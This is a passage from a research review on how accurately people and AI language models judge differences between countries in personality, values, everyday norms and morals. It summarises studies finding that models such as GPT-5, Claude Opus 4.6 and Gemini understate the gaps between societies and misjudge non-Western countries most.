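The results can be quite different when stereotypes are measured against another standard. Jussim and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Steven Heine and others that compared national stereotypes with behavior and found them highly accurate. They also cite a study in which Danes estimated, with high accuracy, how likely members of 70 immigrant groups were to receive public assistance. So people can know a good deal about nationalities, at least when asked about something visible or widely reported.

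Another criticism is that most people making these judgments have spent little time abroad, so they may not know what is distinctive about their own country. But Timothy Church and Marcia Katigbak asked Americans and Filipinos who had lived in both countries for at least three years to compare the two, and these judgments didn't correlate with average self-ratings either. A seven-country study led by Anu Realo found better agreement when people rated their own personality and the national character on the same questionnaire, which suggests that mismatched questionnaires had caused some of the earlier disagreement.

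Defenders of the original finding have responded with more data. *The inaccuracy of national character stereotypes* (2013) argues that average self-ratings are a valid standard and adds 3,323 descriptions of typical adolescents, adults and old people in 26 cultures. The descriptions were consistent with one another and with earlier stereotypes, but only weakly related to measured personality. Snefjella and colleagues consider the dispute unsettled, but think the defenders explain the evidence so far more simply.

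Their own research offers one reason people might agree on a stereotype that personality tests don't support. Using 40 million tweets, they identified the words and emojis that most distinguished Canadians from Americans, then asked people who didn't know the source of these words and emojis what sort of person would use them. The resulting personality profiles closely resembled the national stereotypes. A country's public language can evidently suggest a character that its people don't report having. The study doesn't establish that language causes the stereotypes, since something else could cause both.

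### National values

Values are distinct from personality, and little research has tested how well people know other countries' values. Most of the studies cover only two or three groups, often with students as judges. In *Cultural Value Differences, Value Stereotypes, and Diverging Identities in Intergroup Conflicts*, Dobewall and Strack (2011) wrote that little was known about the accuracy of such judgments. For their own study, 152 ethnic Estonian and 54 Russian-speaking students in Estonia rated the values of typical members of both groups. Dobewall and Strack compared these ratings with the European Social Survey on two dimensions. Self-transcendence is concern for others as opposed to personal success and power, and conservation is attachment to tradition and security as opposed to openness to change.

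Subtracting the score of the Russian-speaking minority from that of ethnic Estonians gives these gaps:

| Dimension | Measured gap | Judged by ethnic Estonians | Judged by Russian speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-transcendence | +0.41 | +0.40 | −0.56 |
| Conservation | −0.26 | +0.59 | +0.98 |

Dobewall and Strack had expected the students to exaggerate real differences, but both groups thought ethnic Estonians were more conservative, and the survey found the opposite. The Estonian students' estimate of the gap in self-transcendence was almost perfect, but I wouldn't give them much credit for it, because each group rated itself as more concerned about others, so one of them was bound to get the direction right. Both groups also rated everyone as far more self-interested than survey respondents rated themselves.

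The most encouraging results are in *Accuracy and contrast in national value stereotypes* (Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and colleagues, 2012), which studied people in Russia who were planning to move to Finland. Most were Ingrian Finns, a minority with Finnish ancestry. The prospective migrants described the typical Finn's values very accurately, but the Ingrian Finns inaccurately described the typical Russian as the opposite of both themselves and the typical Finn. Finns living in Finland were generally inaccurate about both Finns and Russians.

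A follow-up makes the migrants' success look less impressive. Lönnqvist, Jasinskaja-Lahti and Verkasalo (2013), in *Group-level and intraindividual stability of national stereotypes*, followed 192 of the migrants from before their move to Finland until one to two and a half years after it. Before the move, the Ingrian Finns' beliefs about Finnish values explained 50% of the variation among Finns' actual values, which is equivalent to a correlation of about 0.71. Their own values correlated with the Finns' at 0.94, so they would have done better by assuming that Finns were like them. Living in Finland didn't make their beliefs more accurate.

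These correlations measure only dispositional accuracy, so they don't measure whether the migrants knew how Finns and Russians differ. They are also imprecise because they cover only ten values. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so a result of "no accuracy" for Finns' view of themselves doesn't rule out a moderate relationship.

People can also make countries look too similar by assuming that others think as they do. Everett and Stening (1980), in *Intercultural Interpersonal Perceptions*, studied 96 pairs of Australian and Japanese managers who worked for Japanese companies in Australia. The managers tended to attribute their own views on work to their partners, even on the questions where the two cultures differed most. *Validity of Auto- and Heterostereotypes among Japanese and American Students* found that when students predicted how people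 would behave in disagreements, the validity of their stereotypes depended on how similarly the two cultures reacted to the situation. Many of the stereotypes reflected the same assumption that others share one's views, known as "false consensus".

Some mistakes about values don't change the perceived gap between countries, as long as people make them about every country. *The Perception of Family, City, and Country Values is often Biased* (Hanel, Wolfradt and colleagues, 2018) found in four studies in Brazil, Germany and the United Kingdom that people underestimate how much their compatriots care about the most important values and overestimate how much they care about the least important. In one of these studies, German students rated the importance of power at 2.9 out of 6 for themselves and 4.9 for their country. *On being better than average in values* (Elster, Bardi and colleagues,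 2026) found a related bias in the United States, China, Malaysia and Israel, where people thought the values they prized mattered less to others than to themselves.

Real value differences between groups are often small, which makes them easy to exaggerate. *Correcting misperceptions of fundamental differences between U.S. Republicans and Democrats* (Wolf and Hanel, 2024) notes that even Leave and Remain voters in the Brexit referendum share about 90% of their values. Yet *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) cites a survey in which three quarters of people in Ontario felt that Muslim immigrants had fundamentally different values from their own.

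Hanel, Maio and colleagues suggest that people may be thinking of how values show up in behavior, where countries can differ more. They give the example of Turkey, where people value equality about as much as other Europeans do but support gender equality less. Someone who says that Turks care less about equality would therefore be right if they meant equality between men and women, even though surveys of abstract values show little difference.

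## Do models put countries too close together?

Models put countries too close together on norms of everyday behavior. In a test covering 90 societies, four leading models estimated the differences between societies to be less than half their real size and were often wrong about which societies were more permissive. Studies of broader values and of life satisfaction mostly suggest that models understate those differences too, though few measure the size of the gaps directly.

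### Everyday norms in 90 societies

Eriksson and colleagues compared the models' predictions with the Global Study of Everyday Norms, for which 25,422 people rated scenarios in 2023 and 2024. Each scenario combines one of 15 behaviors, such as arguing, kissing or reading a newspaper, with one of 10 situations, such as a party. Ratings run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to +2.5 (extremely appropriate). They measure norms of conduct rather than broad values, so a person who cares about tradition may still not mind someone singing in the park.

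The researchers first asked GPT-5 five times for each society's average rating of each scenario and averaged the replies. GPT-5 made societies look too similar, but it was better at telling them apart when people consider the behavior vulgar. The researchers preregistered both patterns as predictions before collecting data from three more models. Both predictions held for all three.

For each scenario, Eriksson and colleagues calculated the overall gap ratio (how widely the model's estimates vary across societies, relative to how widely the survey averages vary) and the correlation between the estimates and the survey averages. The table gives the averages over all 150 scenarios. The last two columns give the same measures calculated across the scenarios within each society, then averaged over the societies.

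| Model | Gap ratio between societies | Correlation between societies | Spread ratio within a society | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 1.58 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 1.42 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 1.33 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 1.51 | 0.87 |

The models compressed the gaps between societies in most scenarios, with a gap ratio below 1 for 83% to 93% of them depending on the model, but exaggerated the gaps in some others. The correlations were below 0.30 for about half to two thirds of the scenarios, low enough that a model often placed the wrong societies at the permissive end.

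Some of the measured variation between societies is sampling error, because a typical average came from only 54 ratings. Removing it raises the gap ratios slightly, to between 0.47 and 0.54. Removing the randomness in both the survey and the models' answers raises the correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40.

The samples are a bigger concern. On average, 70% of a society's respondents were students, and the mean age was 28. Eriksson and colleagues found that averages for students alone were almost identical to those for all respondents, with a correlation of 0.98, but this offers limited reassurance because most respondents were students. A better check was to ask GPT-5 about university students. Its correlation with the students' answers was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when the prompt mentioned only people from that society.

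Recruitment also differed between societies, which could create differences between the samples that don't exist between the societies themselves. The correction for sampling error can't remove these, because it compares two halves of each society's respondents, and both halves were recruited the same way. But there is some evidence that the samples are good enough. Their averages for belief in God, gender equality and freedom of choice correlate at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys. And even if a third of the measured variance between societies came from recruitment, GPT-5's gap ratio would rise only from 0.49 to about 0.60.

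### Good knowledge of one society

The weak correlations between societies are surprising because models do so well on a single society. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper from the same research group, used nearly the same prompt for 555 scenarios in the United States. GPT-4.5's estimates explained 89% of the variation in Americans' average ratings, and GPT-5's 91%. GPT-4.5 was closer to the average than all 555 participants.

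That comparison favors the model, because the participants gave their own ratings of the scenarios instead of guessing the average. Someone who knew exactly what other Americans think, but disagreed with them, would have counted as inaccurate. Strimling and colleagues reply that people rating appropriateness mostly report what society expects, not what they personally prefer. That seems fair for belching in church, but less so for bringing a dog to the park.

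The models' advantage over individuals doesn't extend to every society. Eriksson and colleagues made the same comparison in all 90 societies and found that GPT-5 was closer to the local average than 55% of respondents were, on average, but this figure ranged from 5% to 94% across societies. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, averaging 82%.

The correlations between societies, which are low, measure between-group accuracy. The correlations within societies are high, but they measure only dispositional accuracy, since people nearly everywhere think it is worse to shout in anger than to talk.

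The table also rules out the simple explanation that models compress the differences between societies because they avoid extreme numbers. Within a society, their estimates varied 33% to 58% more across scenarios than the survey averages did. GPT-5 exaggerated the difference between acceptable and unacceptable behavior but understated the difference between societies. Eriksson and colleagues say that the models may lack information about particular societies, that the prompts may fail to bring it out, or that the models may fail to turn it into the right numbers. Their data can't separate these explanations.

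### Kissing and newspapers

The models did much better on some behaviors than others. GPT-5's average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing, 0.58 for flirting and 0.42 for cursing, but only 0.12 for using a mobile phone, 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The order was much the same for the other three models.

Survey participants had also chosen the main complaint that someone who disapproved of a behavior would have about it, from options including "vulgar", "inconsiderate" and "lacks sense". The more often they chose "vulgar" for a behavior, the more accurately the models estimated how societies differed in judging it. Larger disagreements between societies are easier to detect, so the researchers controlled for how much societies disagreed about each behavior. The relationship remained, with partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. Choosing "inconsiderate" or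 "lacks sense" more often didn't predict better accuracy.

One possible reason is that people write about differences in sexual norms, for example in travel advice or news stories, but rarely about differences in how Danes and Peruvians feel about newspapers. Eriksson and colleagues treat this as provisional because they had only 15 behaviors to compare, but removing any one of them, including kissing, left the relationship for GPT-5 nearly unchanged.

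If they are right, questions about divorce or homosexuality should be easier for models than questions about most everyday norms. Testing models on the World Values Survey's questions about sexual morality might then overstate how well they represent cultural differences in general.

### Should the models make the differences larger?

The calibration slope (the correlation divided by the gap ratio) suggests that GPT-5's differences should not simply be doubled. For GPT-5 the slope is 0.27/0.49, or about 0.55, so when GPT-5 estimates that two societies differ by one point on a typical scenario, the best guess is that they really differ by about half a point. Its estimates are less spread out than the survey results, but still too spread out given how weakly they correlate with those results.

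This slope is a rough calculation from averages over many scenarios, and Eriksson and colleagues do not report it. The next table shows the same calculation for each model, first with the uncorrected figures and then with the paper's corrections for noise.

| Model | Uncorrected slope | Slope with the paper's corrections | Slope with model noise fully removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
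| GPT-5.4 | 0.56 | 0.70 | 0.91 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.90 |

In the middle column, the corrected correlation excludes randomness in the model's answers, but the corrected gap ratio still includes it. For the last column, we also multiply the gap ratio by the square root of the reliability of the model's answers to remove this randomness. This approximates the slope we would get from averaging very many replies instead of five. GPT-5.4 and Gemini would then be nearly calibrated, so most of their excess spread is probably noise. Claude's replies hardly vary, so averaging more of them wouldn't help much.

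The errors show what is at stake. For a gap ratio *k* and a correlation *r*, the squared error, as a multiple of the error from assuming that societies don't differ at all, is

1 − 2*rk* + *k*².

With the uncorrected averages, this error is 0.98 for GPT-5 and GPT-5.4, 1.00 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. On a typical scenario, the differences estimated by three of the four models are about as useful as assuming that countries don't differ. Stretching GPT-5's estimates until they varied as much as the survey averages would raise its error to 1.46, while shrinking them by the calibration slope would lower it to 0.93.

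But results for a typical scenario seem to understate how well the models reproduce large differences between societies. In a smaller comparison of 16 societies and 30 scenarios, Eriksson and colleagues also regressed the models' differences on the measured ones, pooling all the scenarios. If every scenario were like the average one, GPT-5's slope would be its correlation times its gap ratio, or 0.235 × 0.46 = 0.11. The actual slope was 0.40. A pooled regression gives more weight to scenarios on which societies differ a lot, and GPT-5 evidently predicts those differences much better. The other three models show the same pattern.

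The calibration slope for all these scenarios together equals 0.40 divided by the square of their overall gap ratio, so it is below 1 only if that ratio is above 0.63. Eriksson and colleagues report only the average of the separate ratios, so the slope can't be calculated. The differences GPT-5 predicts for newspapers and talking are probably larger than its accuracy justifies, but its predictions could be about right, or even too cautious, where the real differences are large. Doubling every predicted difference would make the estimates for newspapers and talking worse, even if it improved the others.

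### Asking in the local language

The main prompts were all in English. The researchers repeated the task for the same 16 societies and 30 scenarios, using the language of each society's survey.

| Model | Gap ratio, English | Gap ratio, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
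| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Every model improved on both measures but still compressed the differences. Larger differences weren't always better calibrated. Claude's gap ratio doubled while its correlation barely rose, so its calibration slope, again calculated from averages, fell from 0.59 to 0.35. Gemini's slope rose from 0.65 to 0.74.

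A second experiment helps explain where the extra differences came from. The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in English and in each of the four countries' languages. GPT-5.4's gap ratio stayed between 0.26 and 0.48 when it answered about all four countries in the same language, but reached 0.75 when it answered about each country in that country's own language. Much of the added variation therefore seems to come from using different languages, perhaps because a model uses the rating scale differently in Chinese than in German. Claude's gap ratio, however, rose even when it answered about all four countries in a single language other than English. No model's answers clearly tracked the real differences better with the extra variation, though with four countries only a large improvement would have been visible.

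Algeria and Saudi Arabia make a cleaner comparison, because people in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. None of the models reproduced the measured differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic.

### Broad values and life satisfaction

Everyday norms might be unusually hard for models. Daryani and colleagues give a more favorable verdict on broad values, describing models as "accurate in space" in the title of their study of the Inglehart–Welzel map. But a model can place countries in roughly the right parts of the map and still put them too close together.

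Abels and colleagues found signs of this on the same map. When they asked Gemma 4 31B, a model from Google, to answer as the average person from a country, its answers moved toward that country's real position but consistently fell short. With no country named, its answers landed among those of Catholic Europe. If a model starts from the same place for every country and never moves far enough, the countries end up too close together. But nine of the ten countries tested were on the outer edge of the map, where errors are more likely to point inward than outward. A test of countries near the middle might give less consistent results.

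Asking models for an estimate may bring out more of what they know than asking them to role-play. In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put 101 World Values Survey questions to four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Three of the four came closer to the survey when asked to predict how a person from the country would answer than when asked to answer as that person, while Claude did equally well both ways. The score measures closeness to one country at a time, so it doesn't show whether the gaps between countries were the right size, but the result suggests that the compression Eriksson and colleagues found wasn't caused by an unfavorable kind of request.

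The clearest evidence from outside everyday norms concerns life satisfaction, which isn't a value but comes from the same survey. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) gave four models descriptions of 64,000 World Values Survey respondents in 64 countries, including where each person lived, and asked them to predict each person's life satisfaction. The researchers then estimated how much country mattered after accounting for factors such as income, health and employment. These country effects ranged from −2.1 to +1.0 points in the real answers. In the models' predictions, they mostly stayed between −0.5 and +0.5, and for Llama 3.3 70B between −0.2 and +0.2.

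The models understated differences in satisfaction between countries at both ends of the range. People in Mexico, Colombia and Peru are unusually satisfied given their circumstances, but the models gave these places country effects near zero or below. They put Ethiopia, Iraq and Zimbabwe only slightly below average, though these countries actually had the lowest effects. However, the models overstated how much unemployment and poor health reduce satisfaction so, as with everyday norms, they didn't shrink every difference. The four models were small or are now old, so their exact results are a poor guide to current systems.

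The evidence on moral values is mixed. Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, had open-weight models answer the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from the perspective of 19 cultures, 50 times each. Llama 3.1 8B's answers differed less between cultures than the human answers did, especially on loyalty and authority, where the human samples differed most. Mistral 7B's averages varied more between cultures, but its answers were far from the human ones overall. On 34 of the 36 questions, its differences between cultures were too small to distinguish from chance, so some of the extra variation was probably random.

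### Earlier models

Some of the first studies also show compression, though the evidence is weaker. Meijer, Mohammadi and Bagheri (2024), in *LLMs as mirrors of societal moral standards*, tested very small models, such as GPT-2, on 19 moral topics from the World Values Survey. The average variance between countries was 0.075 in the survey and between 0.004 and 0.021 in the models. Dividing the model variances by the survey variance and taking square roots gives gap ratios of about 0.2 to 0.5, similar to those of the much stronger models of 2026.

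I wouldn't give the similarity much weight, because the models' scores came from the probabilities of phrases, and there is no reason to expect those to vary on the same scale as survey answers. The models' failure to identify the topics on which countries differ most is more telling. Those topics are sex before marriage and homosexuality, but two of the models placed one of them among the three topics with the most agreement.

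Later models did better on the same topics. Mohammadi and colleagues report that GPT-4o's ratings correlate at 0.50 with the World Values Survey and at 0.62 with a Pew survey. These figures cover every combination of country and topic, though, so they could partly come from GPT-4o rating stealing as worse than divorce, as people do everywhere.

For *Large language models can replicate cross-cultural differences in personality*, Niszczota, Janczak and Misiak (2025) had GPT-4 take a ten-question personality test in August 2023, 1,000 times as an American adult and 1,000 times as a South Korean adult. In earlier human studies, Americans had scored higher on all five traits. GPT-4 reproduced the direction of all five differences when it answered as Americans in English and as Koreans in Korean. The table gives the American average minus the Korean average, on a scale from 2 to 14.

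| Trait | Human gap | GPT-4, each in own language | GPT-4, both in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.41 | 0.44 | 1.14 |
| Agreeableness | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.29 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.38 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Emotional stability | 1.30 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| Openness | 2.30 | 0.72 | 0.47 |

When GPT-4 simulated each group in its own language, it understated four of the five gaps and got extraversion almost exactly right. When it simulated both groups in English, it understated the same four gaps much more, but nearly tripled the gap in extraversion. GPT-4 may have been able to draw on the idea of the reserved Korean in any language.

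The result changes when the gaps are measured in standard deviations, as Niszczota and colleagues report them. GPT-4 then exaggerated four of the five differences in the own-language comparison and compressed only openness. On agreeableness, for example, the simulated gap was smaller than the real one in points (0.74 versus 0.96) but larger in standard deviations (0.88 versus 0.48), because the simulated Americans and Koreans varied much less among themselves than real ones do.

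## Which values and countries do models misjudge?

Models misjudge non-Western countries more than Western ones, and they do worse on honesty, violence and purity than on sex and family life. The same model can exaggerate the difference between two countries on one value, understate it on another and reverse it on a third, so its overall gap ratio can be close to 1 even when few of the individual gaps are right.

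### Moral concern in 48 countries

In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* (*PNAS*, March 2026), Aliah Zewail, Alexandra Figueroa, Jesse Graham and Mohammad Atari tested whether models misjudge other cultures' morals the way liberals and conservatives misjudge each other's. Their human data came from 90,802 people in 48 countries, who rated moral statements from 1 to 5. These ratings give each country a score on each of the six moral foundations, such as care and purity.

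*Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the researchers weighted the human answers to match each country's mix of ages and sexes. They then asked several OpenAI models, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, how the average person in each country would answer the same questions, and repeated each question ten times. They ran similar tests on Meta's Llama models and Google's Gemini Pro. All of these models are now old.

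The researchers expected valence inaccuracy, a bias for or against a whole group. Models learn mostly from Western text, so they might overestimate how much Westerners care about morality and underestimate how much everyone else does. The researchers measured a country's total error as the straight-line distance between its estimated and measured scores. Like the distances on the cultural map, this doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low, so detecting valence inaccuracy requires checking the signs of the errors.

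The errors were mostly in the expected direction. The models overestimated overall moral concern in Western countries such as the United States, Canada and Australia, and underestimated it in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The errors were largest in the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. In a conference abstract, *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026) also report that models stereotype the Middle East more than any other region.

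The errors also differed between moral foundations. The models tended to overestimate care and authority in Western countries. They underestimated equality and purity almost everywhere, particularly in less Westernized regions.

The models seem to have compressed cultural differences on purity, although the word "stereotyping" might suggest that they exaggerated them. *Cross-Cultural Value Attribution in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) summarizes an earlier study of 25 populations, in which authority, loyalty and purity varied most between populations and people outside the West tended to care more about purity. Suppose purity really averages 2.8 in a Western country and 3.8 in a non-Western one, and a model answers 2.6 and 3.2. The model has underestimated both, but the non-Western country by more, so the gap has shrunk from 1.0 to 0.6. Exaggerating the usual image of traditional societies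 would have led to the opposite mistake, an estimate of purity there that was too high.

People in the 25 populations endorsed care fairly evenly, so a model that overestimates it only in the West would show a difference that hardly exists among real people.

To check whether asking in English had caused the problem, the researchers surveyed another 4,666 people in nine non-English-speaking countries and prompted the models in the same languages, which included Arabic, Spanish and Urdu. The models still underestimated moral concern in the non-Western populations. The researchers also tested the models using Morality-as-Cooperation, a theory that divides morality into seven ways of cooperating, such as helping family, returning favors and being brave. The models again made large errors for non-Western populations in this test, which used data from 63 countries in 29 languages.

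These checks make it unlikely that the result comes from English or from one questionnaire. They help less in deciding whether the models are biased against non-Western countries. Judd and Park's test for valence inaccuracy needs both flattering and unflattering traits, but here a high score on any of the six foundations, or on any of the seven kinds of cooperation, means more moral concern. If people in some countries agree more readily with any statement, they will score high on everything. A model that doesn't account for this habit would seem biased against those countries even if it represented their morals accurately. But a general habit of agreeing can't explain why the models did worse on purity than on care, so some of the error must be specific to particular foundations.

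The human data also came from an online survey, whose respondents may be more educated and more connected to the rest of the world than other people in their countries. If that makes them more Western in outlook, the survey probably understates how much their countries differ from Western ones, and the models' errors on purity would be larger than they seem.

### One scale from liberal to conservative

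Strimling, Krueger and Karlsson (2024), in *GPT-4's One-Dimensional Mapping of Morality*, describe more specifically how a model can get whole groups of values wrong. In October 2023 they had GPT-4 estimate the average answer in 63 countries to 18 questions about what is justifiable, using the same 10-point scale as the divorce question. They put each question on a common scale before calculating correlations, so that these reflect only differences between countries.

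The correlation between GPT-4's estimates and the survey was 0.90 for homosexuality but only 0.03 for dodging fares on public transport. Strimling and colleagues found that the questions fell into two groups. The "personal-sexual" questions include abortion, divorce, casual sex and euthanasia, and the "violent-dishonest" ones include wife-beating, stealing, bribery and cheating on taxes. The table gives the correlations.

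| Questions | High-income countries | Low-income countries |
|---|---|---|
| Personal-sexual | 0.77 | 0.58 |
| Violent-dishonest | 0.30 | −0.16 |

GPT-4 judged attitudes toward sex and family life in poor countries more accurately than attitudes toward violence and dishonesty in rich ones, so the topic mattered more than the country's wealth. For violence and dishonesty in low-income countries, its estimates had a slight negative correlation with actual attitudes (the paper's abstract omits the minus sign), meaning that the countries it rated as more tolerant tended to be less tolerant.

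The reason seems to be that GPT-4 placed countries on a single scale. In its estimates, countries that accept divorce and homosexuality also condemn violence and dishonesty, with a correlation of −0.86 between the two groups of questions. The actual correlation is 0.14, which isn't distinguishable from zero.

To find out what the scale was, the researchers had GPT-4 rate each country from 0 (conservative) to 100 (extremely liberal). The ratings correlated at 0.93 with GPT-4's estimates for the personal-sexual questions and at −0.85 with its estimates for the violent-dishonest ones. They correlated at 0.84 with the actual survey results on personal-sexual questions, such as those about abortion, but at only −0.13 on violent-dishonest questions, such as those about theft. Armenia and the Philippines are further apart on the violent-dishonest questions than any other two countries in the survey,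 but GPT-4 gave them almost the same score.

GPT-4 made conservative countries seem too tolerant of violence and dishonesty relative to liberal ones. Zewail and her coauthors later found a similar error, in which models made non-Western countries seem less concerned about morality in general than they are. We would expect neither result from a model that simply exaggerated how traditional these countries are.

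GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may distinguish the two kinds of question better. But the pattern fits Eriksson and colleagues' more recent results for kissing and newspapers.

### Changing only the language

Some researchers leave the country out of the prompt and change only the language, on the theory that a question in Arabic should bring out values from Arabic texts. Comparing this method with cultural prompting separates the effect of a language from that of a country's name.

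Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o mini 13 questions about what is justifiable. They asked each question ten times in each language that interviewers had used for the World Values Survey and the European Values Study. For a country with several languages, they averaged the results, weighting each language by its share of the country's interviews. For Kenya, for example, answers in English make up 86% of the average and answers in Swahili 14%.

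They then calculated the distance between every pair of countries, once from the survey and once from the model's answers, and subtracted the model's distance from the survey's. A positive result means the two countries are closer together in the model's answers than in the survey. The result was usually positive for a Western country paired with a non-Western one. Within each group, the model's distances tended to be slightly larger than the survey's, except between countries that share a language.

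Some of this must come from the method. Argentina, Chile and Mexico get identical answers because all their interviews were in Spanish. Kenya, Singapore and Nigeria, where most interviews were in English, get answers that partly match Britain's, which pulls them toward the West whatever the model has learned about them. The study is therefore stronger evidence that language is a poor substitute for country than that GPT-4o mini hasn't learned how countries differ.

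The results also varied by topic. On cheating on taxes, bribery, fare-dodging and false benefit claims, the model condemned nearly everything in nearly every language, so its answers barely differed between countries and were stricter than those of most populations. On the death penalty, suicide and prostitution, it was more permissive than people in non-Western countries but showed no consistent error for Western ones.

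It is harder to tell which way the model errs on homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, because Vicario and colleagues make two claims that can't both be true in general. In their results, they describe the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but they also report that its answers in all languages clustered around typical Western values, which are more accepting on these topics.

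The model was probably too permissive for non-Western countries on these questions, where its errors were negative. The appendix defines the error as the survey's average minus the model's, so a negative error means the model was more permissive than the public. The main text is less consistent, calling errors "negative" both where the model is stricter than the public, as on taxes, and where it is more permissive, as on the death penalty. But the appendix's definition fits the clustering around Western values. This reading also explains why the two groups of countries moved closer together, which Vicario and colleagues attribute mainly to this set of topics.

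Political violence was the exception. People nearly everywhere say it is hardly ever justifiable, so the real differences between countries are small, but the model's answers varied much more and in many languages were near the middle of the scale. Vicario and colleagues suggest that the model's answers depend on how it interprets "political violence", which could mean anything from a scuffle at a protest to an assassination. If so, the extra variation may come from translation rather than from differences between countries. The result also rests on a single question, so it is weak evidence that models exaggerate differences in political values.

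### Saudi Arabia and the United States

JEV, a model that TypeSafe AI released in September 2026, returns a probability for each answer option instead of text. Researchers can use these probabilities to calculate the average answer.

Asseri and Asseri (2026), in *Calibrated to Whom?*, gave JEV the 24 questions of the Values Survey Module 2013, which measures the six dimensions in the current version of Hofstede's framework. Two of these are long-term orientation, which is about thrift and persistence, and indulgence, which is about how freely people enjoy themselves. The researchers described the respondent as Saudi or American in 12 matched ways, giving the country alone or adding a gender, an age group or both. They also included a version that described no respondent. They asked each question 30 times for every combination of description, language (English or Arabic) and request format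 (eight in all), collecting 288,000 answers.

The scores on each dimension include an arbitrary constant, so the researchers compared only the gaps between the two countries, where the constant cancels out. Their main benchmark, the gap between the countries' published Hofstede scores, is rough because those scores come from different samples, years and versions of the questionnaire.

The table gives the Saudi score minus the American score in the format TypeSafe recommends. The whole numbers in the last column are estimates based on JEV's average answers to individual questions.

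| Dimension | Hofstede's scores | JEV, English | JEV, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power distance | +55 | +36.8 | +26.0 |
| Individualism | −66 | −73.6 | −54.1 |
| Masculinity | −2 | +9.6 | +6 |
| Uncertainty avoidance | +34 | +15.5 | +5.2 |
| Long-term orientation | +10 | −33.0 | −21 |
| Indulgence | −16 | −43.2 | −35 |

Asseri and Asseri summarize these gaps with two measures. The share is how far JEV's gaps go in the direction of Hofstede's. To calculate it for English, multiply JEV's gap by Hofstede's on each dimension and add up the results:

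2,024 + 4,858 − 19 + 527 − 330 + 691 = 7,751.

Then divide by the sum of Hofstede's squared gaps, which is 8,897. The result is 87%. In Arabic the share is 62%.

Power distance and individualism, where Hofstede's gaps are largest, contribute almost 90% of the total. Getting long-term orientation backwards therefore lowers JEV's share by only about 5 percentage points, so a share of 87% does not mean that JEV only slightly compressed each difference between the countries.

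The relative discrepancy counts errors in every direction. Subtract Hofstede's gap from JEV's on each dimension, square the six errors and add them up:

331 + 58 + 135 + 342 + 1,849 + 740 = 3,455.

The square root is 58.8, and the same calculation for Hofstede's gaps gives 94.3, so the discrepancy is 58.8/94.3, or 62%. It would be 0% for a perfect model and 100% for a model that gave both countries the same answers. Long-term orientation accounts for more than half of the squared error, and indulgence for another fifth.

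In Arabic the discrepancy is almost the same, at 60%, even though the share is much lower. To see why, we can write the share as the overall gap ratio times the cosine. The gap ratio is the total size of JEV's gaps relative to Hofstede's. The cosine works much like a correlation and measures how well the pattern of gaps matches, whatever their size. The calibration slope is the cosine divided by the gap ratio.

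| | Cosine | Overall gap ratio | Share | Calibration slope | Discrepancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.82 | 1.06 | 87% | 0.77 | 62% |
| Arabic | 0.80 | 0.77 | 62% | 1.03 | 60% |

In English, the overall gap ratio is almost exactly right, but the pattern of differences isn't accurate enough to justify gaps that large. In Arabic, JEV shrinks both correct and incorrect differences. It compresses the difference between the countries by about a quarter, which happens to be close to the best amount given how accurately it reproduces the pattern.

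JEV's gaps are much more useful than assuming that Saudis and Americans are alike. The squared discrepancy is about 0.4, compared with 0.9 to 1.0 for the four models that estimated everyday norms. This comparison favors JEV, however, because Saudi Arabia and the United States are very far apart on Hofstede's dimensions, while most of the 90 societies in the norms study are harder to tell apart.

### Where the tripled and reversed gaps come from

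By Hofstede's scores, Saudis are 16 points less indulgent than Americans. In English, JEV produced a gap of 43 points, nearly three times as large. Most of those 43 points came from two questions. JEV's Saudi respondents rated moderation as more important than its American respondents did, which added about 24 points, and free time for fun as less important, which added about 14. A more conventional prompt, which told JEV to imagine being the person, raised the gap to 61 points.

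Hofstede's Saudi score for long-term orientation is 10 points higher than the American one, but JEV's was 33 points lower. On the questionnaire, national pride and doing favors for friends count as signs of a short-term outlook. On five-point scales, JEV's Saudi respondents were 0.77 points prouder of their country than its American ones and rated favors for friends as 0.48 points more important. The scoring formula multiplies the first difference by 25 and the second by 40, so each takes about 19 points off the Saudi score. The questions about thrift and persistence added back only about 5.

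JEV may have reproduced an image of Saudis as proud and hospitable, which the formula converted into a reversed gap. We can't tell from national scores which of the four answers was wrong, or whether real Saudis would answer the pride question much as JEV did. But the reversal appeared in both languages and in all eight formats, so it wasn't an accident of wording.

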